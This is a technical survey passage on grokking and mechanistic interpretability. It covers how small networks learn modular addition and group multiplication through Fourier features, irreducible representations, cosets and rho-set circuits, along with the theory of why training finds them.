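Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, trained networks on addition modulo 97 with 20% of the pairs. Two-layer MLPs generalised in four of five runs and four-layer MLPs in none. Eight-layer MLPs with residual connections and normalisation generalised in three of five. Manir and Rupa conclude that deeper networks need such stabilisers, but another of their experiments casts doubt on this. In it, plain four-layer MLPs generalised in all five runs when they were twice as wide and trained with weaker weight decay and a higher learning rate. Depth seems to matter less here than the training settings. With settings suited to each, a one-layer transformer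 took on average only 1.11 times as long as an MLP to go from memorising to generalising, although its runs varied much more. These experiments measure when test accuracy rises, so they don't show whether networks that generalise late compute the same thing as those that generalise early.

Regularisation can also change how closely a network's computation fits a few waves. Nanda and colleagues found that networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, spread their embeddings over many frequencies. The cosines at the key frequencies still explained between 71% and 89% of the variance in these networks' logits, compared with 95% in their main network. Every network they trained with weight decay that generalised used some version of the Fourier algorithm, including two-layer networks and networks with moduli of 53 and 109.

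The circuit can also appear as one part of a larger computation. *Assign and Add* (2026) studies a transformer on a task that combines assigning values with adding them. One neuron in the transformer's second-layer MLP responded to pairs of numbers in almost exactly the pattern that theory predicts for a wave of frequency 11. This shows that the familiar form occurs in that layer, but one neuron is little evidence of how much of the layer follows it.

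*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) is the replication furthest from the original setting. A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise. The one in this study was a one-layer transformer. It was given pictures of two handwritten letters, with A to W standing for the numbers 0 to 22, and had to draw the letter for their sum modulo 23. Because it produced an image instead of logits over a list of possible answers, Kim and colleagues used a separate image classifier to identify the letter it had drawn. They trained the model on 90% of the pairs, and it memorised first and generalised much later, although the transformers of Nanda and colleagues had generalised immediately when trained on that share.

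Kim and colleagues found the known circuit when each number always had the same picture. The attention weights and the vectors that the heads copied varied as waves at frequencies 1, 3, 7 and 9. At the input to the MLP, products of a wave in a and a wave in b had largely replaced these separate waves. They then looked at the directions in the activations associated with the right output picture, and found that the products combined along these directions with the signs and pairings that the angle-addition identities require.

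Kim and colleagues' model has to draw as well as add, because each number has 256 different pictures, and their evidence is more about timing than about the circuit. Early in denoising, the activations were concentrated on a few frequencies, but later they no longer were. To test what this change meant, Kim and colleagues added noise to a picture of a wrong answer and let the model continue from there. If they added enough noise to return the model to the early stage, it could still correct the answer. With less noise, it only refined the picture of the wrong answer. The point at which correction began to fail matched fairly well with the point they estimated from the frequencies (R² = 0.84).

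## How networks multiply in groups where order matters

Modular addition is a poor test of how networks multiply in general, because cyclic groups are too simple for rival explanations to be told apart. Over the complex numbers, every irrep of a cyclic group has dimension one. Its matrices are single numbers, each equal to its own trace, and multiplying two of them just adds their angles. Evidence that a network multiplies matrices therefore looks the same as evidence that it adds angles. Looking for cosets doesn't help when the modulus is prime, because a network can then use approximate cosets at best.

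A non-abelian group always has an irrep of dimension two or more, where a matrix contains more information than its trace. In the two-dimensional irrep of S3, the three swaps all have trace 0, but their matrices are three different reflections. Left and right cosets can also differ, as with the subgroup {identity, (12)}. So explanations based on matrices and those based on cosets can predict different things about individual neurons.

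Three teams have studied the question on nearly the same network, which has one hidden layer and no attention. Call the two inputs x and y, and a candidate answer z. Neuron i adds a number l_i(x) to a number r_i(y), applies the ReLU, and contributes to the logit of z with a weight u_i(z):

logit(z) = Σ_i u_i(z) · ReLU[l_i(x) + r_i(y)]

Most versions also add a constant, called a bias, for each z. Before training, l, r and u are arbitrary lists of numbers. Explaining the trained network means describing what these lists have become and why the sum is largest at z = xy.

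### Multiplying matrices

The algorithm that Chughtai and colleagues proposed turns x and y into matrices, multiplies them, and scores each z by the character χ(xyz⁻¹). In S3, for example, the product of x = (12) and y = (23) is (123). In the two-dimensional irrep, ρ(12) has rows (1, 0) and (0, −1), and ρ(23) has rows (−0.5, −0.87) and (−0.87, 0.5). Their product has rows (−0.5, −0.87) and (0.87, −0.5), which is a rotation by 120° and the matrix of (123). Multiplying the two reflections in the opposite order gives a rotation by 120° the other way, which is the matrix of (132).

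The last step multiplies the result by ρ(z⁻¹) and takes the trace. If z = xy, the product is the identity matrix, which has trace 2. If z is the identity or (132), then xyz⁻¹ is a 3-cycle, and the trace is −1. If z is a swap, then xyz⁻¹ is also a swap, and the trace is 0.

| Candidate z | (123) | identity | (132) | (12) | (13) | (23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional irrep | 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
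| Sign irrep | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Sum | 3 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The sign irrep can't determine the right answer alone, because it only separates even permutations (those built from an even number of swaps) from odd ones. Adding its scores still widens the right answer's lead from 2 to 3.

Chughtai and colleagues looked most closely at a network with 128 hidden neurons trained on S5, the group of 120 permutations of five objects. The network used two of the group's seven irreps, the sign irrep and the four-dimensional standard irrep, which describes how permutations shuffle five coordinates that sum to zero. An approximation built from the characters of these two irreps explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and replacing the logits with it lowered the loss by 70%. The neurons fell into separate groups, with 119 for the standard irrep and 7 for the sign irrep, and the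 other 2 never fired.

After a change of coordinates, the team could also recover the product's matrix ρ(xy) in the standard irrep almost exactly from the hidden activations. Deleting the directions that contained these matrices raised the loss from 2.4 · 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, which is worse than the loss of about 4.8 from giving all 120 answers the same probability. Deleting the directions that depended on x alone or y alone made no difference.

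The hidden layer contains the product matrix, and the output depends on it. Chughtai and colleagues worked out how ReLU neurons do the multiplication only for irreps of dimension one, not for the 4 × 4 matrices here. In the neurons of the standard irrep, terms in the product made up 11.3% of the variance, against about 77% for terms in x or y alone. If the output weights belong to one irrep and the answers are right, the hidden layer has to contain something like ρ(xy), whatever steps produced it, so finding it there is less surprising than it sounds.

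### Which irreps a network learns

Chughtai and colleagues then used the algorithm to test the universality hypothesis. They trained networks on seven groups: two cyclic groups, the symmetry groups of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides, S5, S6, and A5, the group of even permutations of five objects. For each group they trained four transformers and four networks with one hidden layer. For every group and both architectures, a few irreps explained at least 93% of the variance in the embeddings and output weights, on average across the runs. They present this as evidence for the weak form of universality.

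They argue against the strong form because the networks differed in detail. In 50 runs on S5 that differed only in their random seed, networks most often learned the sign and standard irreps, but some learned more or different ones. Transformers consistently learned fewer irreps than the simpler networks, despite having more parameters. The order in which networks learned the irreps also varied. The sign irrep usually came first. In the main network, it appeared around epoch 250, while the standard irrep took until about epoch 50,000. One run had two jumps in accuracy because it learned two irreps at different times.

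Chughtai and colleagues had expected networks to prefer simpler irreps, meaning those of lower dimension, but dimension mostly failed to predict which irreps a network learned. S5 has a second four-dimensional irrep, which is the standard irrep multiplied by the sign. It gives better performance for the same overall weight size, but networks learned it less often than the standard irrep, and about as often as either of the two five-dimensional irreps. They never learned the six-dimensional one. Networks did tend somewhat towards lower dimensions, so the researchers suspected that a better measure of complexity existed. They also hoped that real tasks might have a "periodic table" of features, like the list of a group's irreps, from which each network learns a selection.

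### Ruling out answers with cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) came to a different conclusion about the same setting. They trained networks on S5 and S6 and found no evidence that any of them multiplied matrices, except for the one-dimensional sign irrep. In their account, the network determines which cosets contain the product, and these cosets together identify the product.

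Suppose a neuron has to detect whether xy sends object 5 to place 1. The permutation y acts first and sends 5 to some place k, so xy sends 5 to 1 exactly when x sends k to 1. The neuron therefore only needs to compare where y sends 5 with which object x sends to 1. In an example from Stander and colleagues, l(x) is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 depending on which of the five objects x sends to 1. r(y) takes the same values with the opposite sign depending on where y sends 5, so l(x) and r(y) sum to zero exactly when y sends 5 to the object that x sends to 1. This makes l constant on the right cosets of the subgroup that fixes 1, and r constant on the left cosets of the subgroup that fixes 5.

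Of the 25 combinations of values, 5 add up to zero, 10 are positive and 10 are negative. The ReLU loses information by turning the negative sums into zero as well, so the network needs a second neuron with all the signs reversed. Together the two neurons output the absolute value of the sum. When either fires, the product does not send 5 to 1, and the output weights favour the permutations that don't. There are 25 pairs of an object and a place, and enough neurons of this kind rule out every wrong answer. Networks also used other subgroups. The team first noticed the pattern in a neuron whose values were nearly constant on the six cosets of a subgroup of order 20.

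To measure this, Stander and colleagues calculated the ratio of a neuron's input variance within the cosets of a subgroup to its overall variance, and searched all 156 subgroups of S5 and all 1,455 of S6 for the best fit. Across 128 networks trained on S5 and 100 on S6, this ratio was below 1 for over 99.2% of neurons, and below 10⁻⁶ for the vast majority of those. When the researchers removed the neurons with a ratio of 1 or more, accuracy on S5 stayed the same in 126 of the 128 networks and fell to 99% and 98% in the other two.

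Stander and colleagues' strongest argument against the matrix account is that counting cosets produces the same logits. In the S3 example, the count for each z is the number of the three objects that z and xy send to the same place. The count is 3 for the right answer (123), 0 for the identity and (132), and 1 for each swap. Subtracting 1 from each count gives exactly the row of characters for the two-dimensional irrep. One therefore cannot tell from the logits which algorithm produced them. Stander and colleagues prove more generally that the number of shared cosets correlates with the character.

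They also point to facts that the matrix account does not predict, such as neurons being constant on cosets. S5 has far more subgroups than irreps, so the coset and matrix descriptions cannot be translations of each other. The output weights of neurons for the same coset had an average correlation of 81.4%, but the correlation was about zero for neurons that shared only a family of conjugate subgroups (copies of one subgroup that act on different objects). The latter neurons often belong to the same irrep, so the network seems to treat cosets, but not irreps, as units.

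The interventions that Stander and colleagues regarded as their decisive evidence have held up least well. They altered the trained networks in ways that should either break a coset circuit or leave it intact, and got the predicted results. Wu and colleagues repeated the alterations on networks trained to add modulo 53, which have no cosets to use because 53 is prime. Those networks still responded in the same direction every time.

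| Alteration | Accuracy on S5 | Accuracy modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the embeddings of x and y | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one embedding | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace the ReLU by an absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value cut the loss on S5 from about 2 · 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻¹², the result that Stander and colleagues found hardest to reconcile with matrix multiplication. But the same replacement also cut the loss modulo 53. A ReLU outputs half its input plus half the input's absolute value, so if the first half cancels across neurons, the replacement just doubles the useful signal. The interventions could have refuted the coset account and did not, which is some evidence for it, but they would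 also have failed to refute an explanation known to be false of the network.

The coset account also leaves much unspecified. Many choices of l and r cancel when they should, but some of them would also leave the sum close to zero when it should be large. The account requires only that the output weights be lower on one set of permutations than on the rest. It omits the bias, which is large in practice. Its description of each neuron is not enough to deduce that the network gets the right answer.

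### One circuit behind both descriptions

Wu and colleagues examined which combinations of an irrep's entries each neuron uses and found structure that both teams had missed. Their central idea is the ρ-set, a finite set of vectors that the matrices of an irrep ρ permute. The corners of an equilateral triangle form a ρ-set for the two-dimensional irrep of S3, since every symmetry of the triangle moves corners to corners. Five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions form one for the standard irrep of S5. The researchers extracted ρ-sets shaped like a tetrahedron and an icosahedron from the weights of networks trained on S4 and A5.

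The circuit needs a ρ-set B and one more vector **a**, which is the same for all its neurons. There is a neuron for each ordered pair of vectors **b** and **b′** in B. (Sometimes several neurons share the job.) Up to scale, its functions are

l(x) = **b**ᵀρ(x)**a**

r(y) = −**a**ᵀρ(y)**b′**

u(z) = −**b**ᵀρ(z)**b′**

where **v**ᵀ**w** is the dot product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. The matrices preserve lengths and angles, so l(x) equals the dot product of **a** with ρ(x⁻¹)**b**, and ρ(x⁻¹)**b** is again a member of B. So is ρ(y)**b′**. The neuron subtracts the position of one member along **a** from the position of another. If the two are the same vector, the difference is zero and the neuron is silent. This happens exactly when xy moves **b′** to **b**, and the group elements that do so form a coset. The output weight u(z) is lowest for those same elements, because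 a vector's dot product with itself is larger than with any other vector of equal length. A firing neuron therefore counts against the answers that would have silenced it, as Stander and colleagues had described.

Adding up all pairs, and using the fact that x and y only shuffle B, turns the circuit's contribution to the logit of z into

f(z | x, y) = −Σ **b**ᵀρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)**b′** · ReLU[**a**ᵀ(**b** − **b′**)]

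where the sum runs over all **b** and **b′** in B. The element x⁻¹zy⁻¹ is the error in the candidate z. The dot product shows how closely **b** matches **b′** after this error has moved it. The ReLU gives each pair a fixed weight, which depends on how far **b** lies ahead of **b′** along **a** and is zero if they are the same vector. For the right answer there is no error, so a vector matches perfectly only with itself, and those pairs have weight zero. A wrong answer moves some vectors onto others, which produces perfect matches where the weight can be positive, and the minus sign turns these into a penalty.

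In S3, let the corners **b₁**, **b₂** and **b₃** have positions 1, −1 and 0 along **a**. Their dot products are 1 for a corner with itself and −½ for two different corners. The only pairs with positive weight are (**b₁**, **b₂**), with weight 2, and (**b₁**, **b₃**) and (**b₃**, **b₂**), with weight 1 each. The right answer scores ½ · (2 + 1 + 1) = 2. The swap (12) moves **b₂** onto **b₁**, and an answer with that error scores −2 + ½ + ½ = −1. Errors by the swaps (13) and (23) each score 0.5, and errors by either 3-cycle score −1.

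The characters for the same errors are 2 for the identity, 0 for every swap and −1 for every 3-cycle. They explain 80% of the variance in the circuit's scores in this example, so a circuit of this kind would produce the good but imperfect match with characters that Chughtai and colleagues reported. Wu and colleagues prove that the right answer always reaches the maximum for the standard irrep of any group of permutations. For many other irreps, they have only the informal argument about perfect matches.

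The formula also makes the function equivariant in both inputs:

f(z | gx, yh) = f(g⁻¹zh⁻¹ | x, y)

Multiplying x by g on the left moves the score of each answer z to gz, and multiplying y by h on the right moves it to zh, without changing its value. A network that follows the formula exactly is therefore equally confident in its answer for every pair of inputs.

Wu and colleagues show that a function of one group element comes from a ρ-set in this way exactly when it belongs to a single irrep and is constant on the cosets of some subgroup. So each of the earlier teams had found half of a correct description of l and r. Neither half implies the other. A character belongs to a single irrep, but the character of the standard irrep is highest at the identity alone, so it isn't constant on cosets. A function that is constant on cosets, in turn, usually mixes several irreps. Why neurons settle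 on a single irrep is a question about training. The earlier accounts fell short in describing how the neurons fit together.

The ρ-set account also explains why S5 networks learn some irreps more often than others. The number of neurons in an irrep's circuit is the square of the size of its ρ-set. The smallest ρ-set of the standard irrep has 5 vectors, so its circuit needs 25 neurons. The other four-dimensional irrep needs at least 10 vectors and 100 neurons. The six-dimensional irrep needs at least 20 vectors and 400 neurons, more than three times as many as the main S5 network had, which would explain why the networks never learned it. According to Wu and colleagues, this pattern holds for all the irreps: the smaller an irrep's minimum ρ-set, the more often networks learned it. They found the pattern in existing data, so it is a weaker test of the account than a prediction made in advance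 would have been.

### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Both earlier accounts had passed their authors' own tests, so Wu and colleagues wanted a stricter one. They adopted compact proofs, a method from Gross and colleagues that uses an explanation of a network to prove a minimum accuracy for it, with less computation than trying every input. Trying every input gives the exact accuracy without any understanding of the network, so an explanation is judged only by how much computation it saves and how close the proven minimum is to the actual accuracy.

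The proof starts from the network's weights and a description that assigns an irrep and a ρ-set to each neuron. A program builds an idealised network that follows the formula exactly. Since the idealised network treats all inputs alike, one run is enough to find how far the right answer leads the best wrong one. The program then calculates, for each of the 14,400 pairs of inputs, a limit on how much the real logits can differ from the idealised ones. Wherever the lead is larger than this limit, the real network must be right, and the share of such pairs is the guaranteed accuracy. This never exceeds the real accuracy, even if the description is false, though it may then be too low to be useful. For a group with |G| elements and a network with m neurons, the work grows with m|G|², compared with m|G|³ for trying every input.

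Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks. A similar program based on cosets alone guaranteed 0% for all 100, which is useless because it is true of any network. The researchers also couldn't get a useful guarantee from the matrix account alone, because it treats the ReLU step as a black box.

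The other 55 networks also multiplied accurately, with accuracy averaging 100% across all the networks, but the explanation failed for them. Inspection showed that 45 of them departed from the ρ-set account, and their guarantees were close to zero. In some, the vector **a** differed between neurons. These networks had higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had stopped at a poor solution. Others lacked neurons for some pairs of vectors, and Wu and colleagues speculate that these networks approximate the full sum from a sample of its terms. The remaining networks, about ten, showed neither fault, but their weights were presumably too far from the ideal for a guarantee of 95%.

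All 100 networks had neurons that each used a single irrep and were nearly constant on cosets. The observations behind both earlier accounts therefore hold equally well in networks that nobody can yet explain, and a researcher who stopped there would not have noticed the difference. Compact proofs seem more valuable for revealing this difference than for saving time, since 2.20 seconds was already short and the 0.75 seconds exclude the search for the description. That search was fragile, so the team ran it several times for each network and kept the description that gave the best guarantee.

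A failed proof is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the failure may reflect how someone translated an informal explanation into a program. Wu and colleagues concede that their translation of the coset explanation may have been too pessimistic in places. Their own account is also less successful on other groups. Networks departed from it in 48% of cases for S4 and 78% for A5, where missing pairs were much more common. All of these networks had a single hidden layer, so the results don't establish whether a transformer trained on S5 contains complete ρ-set circuits.

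### Two groups that characters cannot tell apart

An experiment posted on an online forum in June 2026 compares the matrix and coset accounts in a one-layer transformer, using two groups of order 104. The dihedral group consists of the 52 rotations and 52 reflections of a regular 52-sided polygon. The dicyclic group has a matching set of 52 rotations, but each of its other elements must be applied four times to return to the identity, while a reflection needs only two. The groups have the same character table, with 4 irreps of dimension one and 25 of dimension two, so a measurement based only on characters cannot distinguish them.

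The dihedral and dicyclic groups differ in their subgroups and in their matrices. The dihedral group has 53 subgroups of order two, while the dicyclic group has one. Each group has 25 two-dimensional irreps. All of the dihedral group's can be written with real matrices, but 13 of the dicyclic group's are quaternionic, meaning that their traces are real but no choice of coordinates makes all their matrices real. A network computes with real numbers, so it needs four dimensions for each of these 13.

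To test the coset account, the author trained simple classifiers to identify the product's coset from the transformer's activations, and they were often perfectly accurate. But the author could predict the coset equally well, on average, from only the few irreps the transformer used, so cosets added nothing beyond those irreps. Without this comparison, a perfect classifier would have looked like strong evidence for cosets.

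The result is limited evidence about the circuit of Stander and colleagues, because the test covered only normal subgroups, whose left and right cosets coincide. The circuit relies mostly on subgroups that aren't normal, such as those generated by a single reflection in the dihedral group. And if the ρ-set account is right, the irreps already contain the coset information, so we would expect to find nothing extra.

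The second test measured how much better the full matrices of xyz⁻¹ explain the logits than their traces do. The author expected a smaller gap for the dihedral group, because real matrices contain fewer independent numbers. Instead the gap was larger, at 6.3% of the variance against 3.8%, across 105 pairs of runs in which both groups had generalised. A result this strong would be very unlikely if there were no real difference (p = 0.0019), but the author cannot explain its direction. An earlier write-up, based on 27 pairs, had found no significant difference (p = 0.25) and concluded that none existed, saying that more data had only made this clearer. That reversal is a reason to wait for someone else to repeat the test. The gap also doesn't show whether a network is multiplying matrices, because a network whose logits were exactly characters would multiply perfectly with a gap of zero.

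The groups differed most clearly in how hard they were to learn. Of the 138 runs on each group, 129 generalised for the dihedral group and 112 for the dicyclic group, where the median run took about twice as long. Seventeen of the 26 dicyclic failures never got beyond memorising, while all nine dihedral failures came close to full accuracy. In the dicyclic runs, the quaternionic irreps were usually the last to form. The same difference in speed appeared with a one-hidden-layer network, although every dicyclic run on that network eventually generalised.

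Neither the matrix account nor the coset account predicts this, because both describe only the finished network. The ρ-set account suggests a reason. The corners of the polygon give the dihedral group a ρ-set of 52 vectors. In a quaternionic irrep that keeps all the elements of the dicyclic group distinct, only the identity leaves any nonzero vector in place, so a ρ-set needs at least 104 vectors. But the experiment did not look for ρ-sets. It is also the unreviewed work of one person, who describes it as a first project in the field. The difference may also depend on the size of the transformer. In a few preliminary runs at four times the width, transformers generalised about as fast on the dicyclic group as on the dihedral group.

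## Why training arrives at these representations

Many of the networks that researchers have analysed multiply in a group by using irreps, but this doesn't explain why training finds such a solution. A network wide enough to memorise a group's multiplication table can fit every example with countless different weight settings. Gradient descent repeatedly changes all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and nothing in that rule refers to sines or matrices.

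Some theorists prove that the best solutions have this form, and others prove that a symmetry of the network makes it the only possible form. A third group studies how the weights change during training, which is harder and so far requires the strongest assumptions.

### Best solutions and forced ones

The margin theorem of Morwani and colleagues concerns the best solution for a network of squaring neurons. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* points out that the theorem uses a non-standard measure of weight size, which adds up the cube of the length of each neuron's weight vector, whereas ordinary weight decay adds up the squares.

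A short calculation shows why a large margin favours one frequency per neuron. Take the network of the previous section with a square in place of the ReLU, so that a neuron adds u(z)·[l(x) + r(y)]² to the logit of z, and let the group be the integers modulo an odd prime p. Consider the average margin, which is the right answer's logit minus the mean of all the logits, summed over all pairs of inputs. The square produces the terms l(x)², r(y)² and 2l(x)r(y). If x is fixed and y runs through all the numbers, then so does x + y, so l(x)² raises the right answers by no more than the average answer and drops out. The same goes for r(y)². That leaves the sum of 2l(x)r(y)u(x + y), which in terms of waves is a constant times

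E = Σ_k L_k R_k U_k cos δ_k

where L_k, R_k and U_k are the amplitudes of frequency k in l, r and u. The angle δ_k is the phase of that wave in l plus its phase in r minus its phase in u. No term mixes two frequencies.

Each cosine is largest when δ_k is zero, so the output phase should equal the sum of the input phases. For the amplitudes, suppose the squares in each of the three lists add up to 1. A neuron that uses a single frequency can then reach E = 1. If it divides its weight equally between two frequencies, every amplitude is about 0.71, each product of three is about 0.35, and E is only about 0.71. With n equally weighted frequencies, E is 1/√n. A single frequency gives a larger E because E multiplies three amplitudes together, while the limit applies to their squares.

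*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* shows that while all the logits are close to zero, the usual loss is approximately a constant minus the average margin. Early training therefore increases E, but knowing where the maximum lies doesn't show that gradient descent reaches it.

*Harmonics of Learning* (Marchetti et al., 2024) argues from symmetry. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang et al., 2026) summarises the result as showing that invariance under a finite group can force a network's weights to recover the group's Fourier transform. The result does not depend on how the network was trained, but it applies only once the network is invariant. A network that has memorised half an addition table is not invariant, so the result leaves open how training produces the symmetry.

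### Frequencies compete inside each neuron

Kunin and colleagues introduced alternating gradient flows in 2025 to describe training that starts from very small weights, where the loss falls in steps. Kunin (2026) explains in *Gradients and Groups* that neurons first turn towards a useful direction while they are still small, and then grow rapidly. The method treats training as two alternating problems, one for dormant neurons and one for active neurons. For squaring networks that learn modular addition, it predicts that Fourier features appear one after another, the most important first. Kunin reports a proof that the method matches gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) in diagonal linear networks, which are much simpler.

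*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* follows individual neurons instead. The researchers trained a network with 512 ReLU neurons on the complete addition table modulo 23. Each neuron ended up with a single frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11. The network used the same weights for both inputs, and the phase of each neuron's output wave was twice that of its input wave, as the condition δ = 0 requires.

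To explain this, the researchers replaced the ReLU with a square and assumed small initial weights. In one neuron, let A be the amplitude of some frequency in the input weights and B its amplitude in the output weights. Early in training they change at approximately these rates:

A: 2p · A · B · cos δ

B: p · A² · cos δ

δ: −p · (4B − A²/B) · sin δ

If A and B start out equal, the bracket is positive and δ moves towards zero from either side. As it does, the cosines approach 1 and the amplitudes grow faster, which speeds up the alignment. The equations for one frequency do not involve any other frequency or neuron, so the frequencies compete only on how fast they grow and do not affect one another.

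Small initial advantages determine which frequency dominates. Suppose the phases are aligned and A = √2 · B, a ratio that these equations preserve. Then B grows at the rate 2pB², so doubling B quadruples its growth rate. If one frequency starts at 1 and another at 0.8, in some small unit, the second has reached only 2.9 when the first reaches 10, and 3.8 when the first reaches 100. The researchers prove that when all frequencies start with the same amplitude, the one with the smallest misalignment dominates with high probability. They call this a lottery ticket mechanism because the random initial weights determine which frequency that is.

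The lottery may also explain why networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding learn every available frequency, a question McCracken and colleagues left open. If each neuron draws its frequency independently and no frequency has an advantage, a few hundred neurons will almost certainly cover all of them. With a trainable embedding, all neurons receive the numbers through the same weights, so they no longer develop independently. The theory does not cover networks of this kind, but the shared weights could be why they learn fewer frequencies.

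As before, the noise from single neurons cancels when their phases are evenly spread. Averaged over all frequencies as well, the logit of c is proportional to

−1 + (p/2)·[c = a + b] + (p/4)·[c = 2a] + (p/4)·[c = 2b]

where a square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the right answer 2 gets 2.5. The answers 3 and 1, which are twice 5 and twice 4, get 0.75 each, and all the others get −1. These false peaks come from sharing the weights between the two inputs, like the Pizza's extra factor. They average out if the inputs have independent phases.

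The cancellation depends on the neurons having varied frequencies and phases. With 128 constructed neurons of fixed strength, the loss was 1.64 when they all used one frequency, 0.029 on average with four frequencies, and below 10⁻¹⁴ with all 11. When the researchers kept all the frequencies but restricted the phases to a fifth of the circle, the loss rose to 4.82, which is worse than guessing.

To test whether squares can reasonably be studied in place of ReLUs, researchers trained a network with ReLUs and then swapped in other functions. Accuracy remained 100% with the absolute value, x², x⁴, x⁸ and the exponential function, but fell to chance with x and x³. The network needs the part of the function that stays the same when x changes sign, which the square has and x and x³ lack. But networks trained with squares from the start often became unstable, because a few neurons with well-aligned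 phases outgrew the rest. The frequencies also separate less cleanly with ReLUs. A neuron that starts with frequency k acquires small amounts of its multiples mk, which shrink roughly as 1/m².

### The same argument for any finite group

The same team went on to prove a version for arbitrary finite groups. He and colleagues make these assumptions:

- The network has one hidden layer, with separate input weights for x and y, and no attention or trainable embedding.
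- Its neurons square their input.
- It trains on the complete multiplication table, with no test set and no weight decay.
- Each neuron's l, r and u start as random lists of length 1, drawn independently and uniformly.
- A small fixed factor keeps the logits close to zero while the directions of l, r and u change. The directions are then frozen, and only the factor grows.

Keeping the lengths fixed prevents a few neurons from outgrowing the others. Under the approximate loss for small logits, each neuron then climbs an energy of its own:

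E = Σ_ρ d_ρ · tr(û(ρ)* r̂(ρ) l̂(ρ))

The sum runs over all irreps except the trivial one. Hats denote Fourier coefficients, which are now matrices, and the star denotes the conjugate transpose. For a cyclic group, this is the earlier sum over frequencies, apart from a constant. By the theorem, with probability one over the random initialization, each neuron ends with a single nontrivial irrep (together with its complex conjugate, if that is a different irrep). The neuron's three coefficients at that irrep have rank one, and û is a positive multiple of r̂l̂.

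The idea of the proof is easiest to follow for a cyclic group. A neuron can settle only where no small change raises E to first order, so the proof classifies these points and rules out the unwanted ones.

At some of these points, E is negative or the neuron has kept only a constant. The difference between the squared amplitudes of frequency k in two of the lists, such as L_k² − R_k², shrinks while E is positive and grows while E is negative. It can't grow forever because the lists have fixed length. He and colleagues show that a neuron can end at such a point only if all three lists started with exactly equal amplitudes at every frequency, which has probability zero.

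At other resting points, several frequencies are in balance. An equal division between two gives E = 0.707 in the units used above. If one frequency has 60% of the squared amplitude and the other 40%, E rises to 0.718, so any imbalance grows. Such a point is a saddle, where a neuron can rest but a slight push can move it away. There are also saddles with E = 0, where the frequencies present in the three lists do not match. He and colleagues extend a known theorem to show that the starting points from which a neuron ends up at a saddle have zero total volume. The remaining resting points have one frequency and aligned phases.

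For a non-abelian group, the neuron could also divide its weight within an irrep. A 4 × 4 coefficient matrix can be a single column multiplied by a row, which has rank one, or a sum of several such products. Spreading the weight over several products lowers the energy, just as spreading it over several frequencies does, and those balances are also unstable.

The neurons in the ρ-set circuit of Wu and colleagues have exactly this form. The coefficient of l(x) = **b**ᵀρ(x)**a** is the column **a** times the row **b**ᵀ. The coefficients of r and u are −**b′aᵀ** and −**b′bᵀ**, and multiplying r̂ by l̂ gives a positive multiple of û. The theorem therefore offers a reason why each neuron settles on one irrep, but not why neurons are constant on cosets. Constancy on cosets presumably depends on the ReLU, because with a square activation the vectors do not have to belong to a finite set that the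 group permutes, as they do in the ρ-set account.

The rank-one claim seems to need an exception for two-dimensional quaternionic irreps, such as the ones that slow down learning in the dicyclic group. In suitable coordinates, the coefficient of any real-valued list of weights in such an irrep has rows (α, β) and (−β̄, ᾱ), where the bar means the complex conjugate. Its determinant is |α|² + |β|², so it has rank two unless it is zero. He et al. state the result for every finite group, but the groups in their experiments have no quaternionic irreps. The argument for a single irrep per neuron does not appear to depend on this point.

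Another gap is that the theorem describes where training with the approximate loss ends after unlimited time, but He et al. prove only that training with the real loss stays close to this path for any fixed period, provided the factor on the output is small enough. Their bound on the difference grows exponentially with time.

The network might still give wrong answers even when every neuron has settled on an irrep. He and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide network gets every product right if the group is abelian and has an odd number of elements. For non-abelian groups, their evidence is experimental and comes mainly from a group of 21 elements with three one-dimensional and two three-dimensional irreps. The network reached full accuracy, each of the 20 neurons they display had settled on one irrep and its conjugate, and the coefficients approached rank one.

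The theorem also doesn't determine which irrep a neuron learns. In the experiments on S4, the group of permutations of four objects, neurons learned higher-dimensional irreps more often, even though low-dimensional ones can reach a higher energy. A random start gives the higher-dimensional irreps more of the neuron's weight, and training amplifies this advantage. Chughtai and colleagues had found the opposite tendency in ReLU networks, which the ρ-set account attributes to the number of neurons that an irrep's circuit needs. A theory in which each neuron increases its own energy can't include this requirement, so it is a poor guide to the mix of irreps in those networks.

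### Starting from the data

Both analyses write the weights in terms of waves or irreps before following them through training. This is legitimate, but it requires knowing beforehand which coordinates will simplify the equations. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* derives the coordinates from the training data.

For small weights, the main terms of the gradient depend on the data only through certain conditional probabilities. Some are the probabilities of each answer z given the first input x. In addition modulo p, these are all equal because one input alone gives no information about the sum, so the corresponding terms cancel. Others are the probabilities of each combination of the second input y and the answer z given x. For a fixed x, these form a matrix with entries of 1/p where z = x + y (mod p) and zero elsewhere. Multiplying a list by this matrix shifts the list cyclically by x places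 and divides each entry by p.

The order in which one applies two shifts makes no difference, so all the shift matrices have the same eigenvectors, meaning lists that a matrix only multiplies by a number. These are the waves. In this basis the equations for different frequencies separate, much as they did above, and the first frequency to take off becomes the dominant one. The terms that survive come from the curvature of the activation function at zero. Accordingly, networks with a linear function could hardly fit the training data and networks with tanh, which has no curvature there, generalised badly, while squares and ReLUs both worked. (The ReLU has a kink at zero, so this derivation does not strictly apply to it.)

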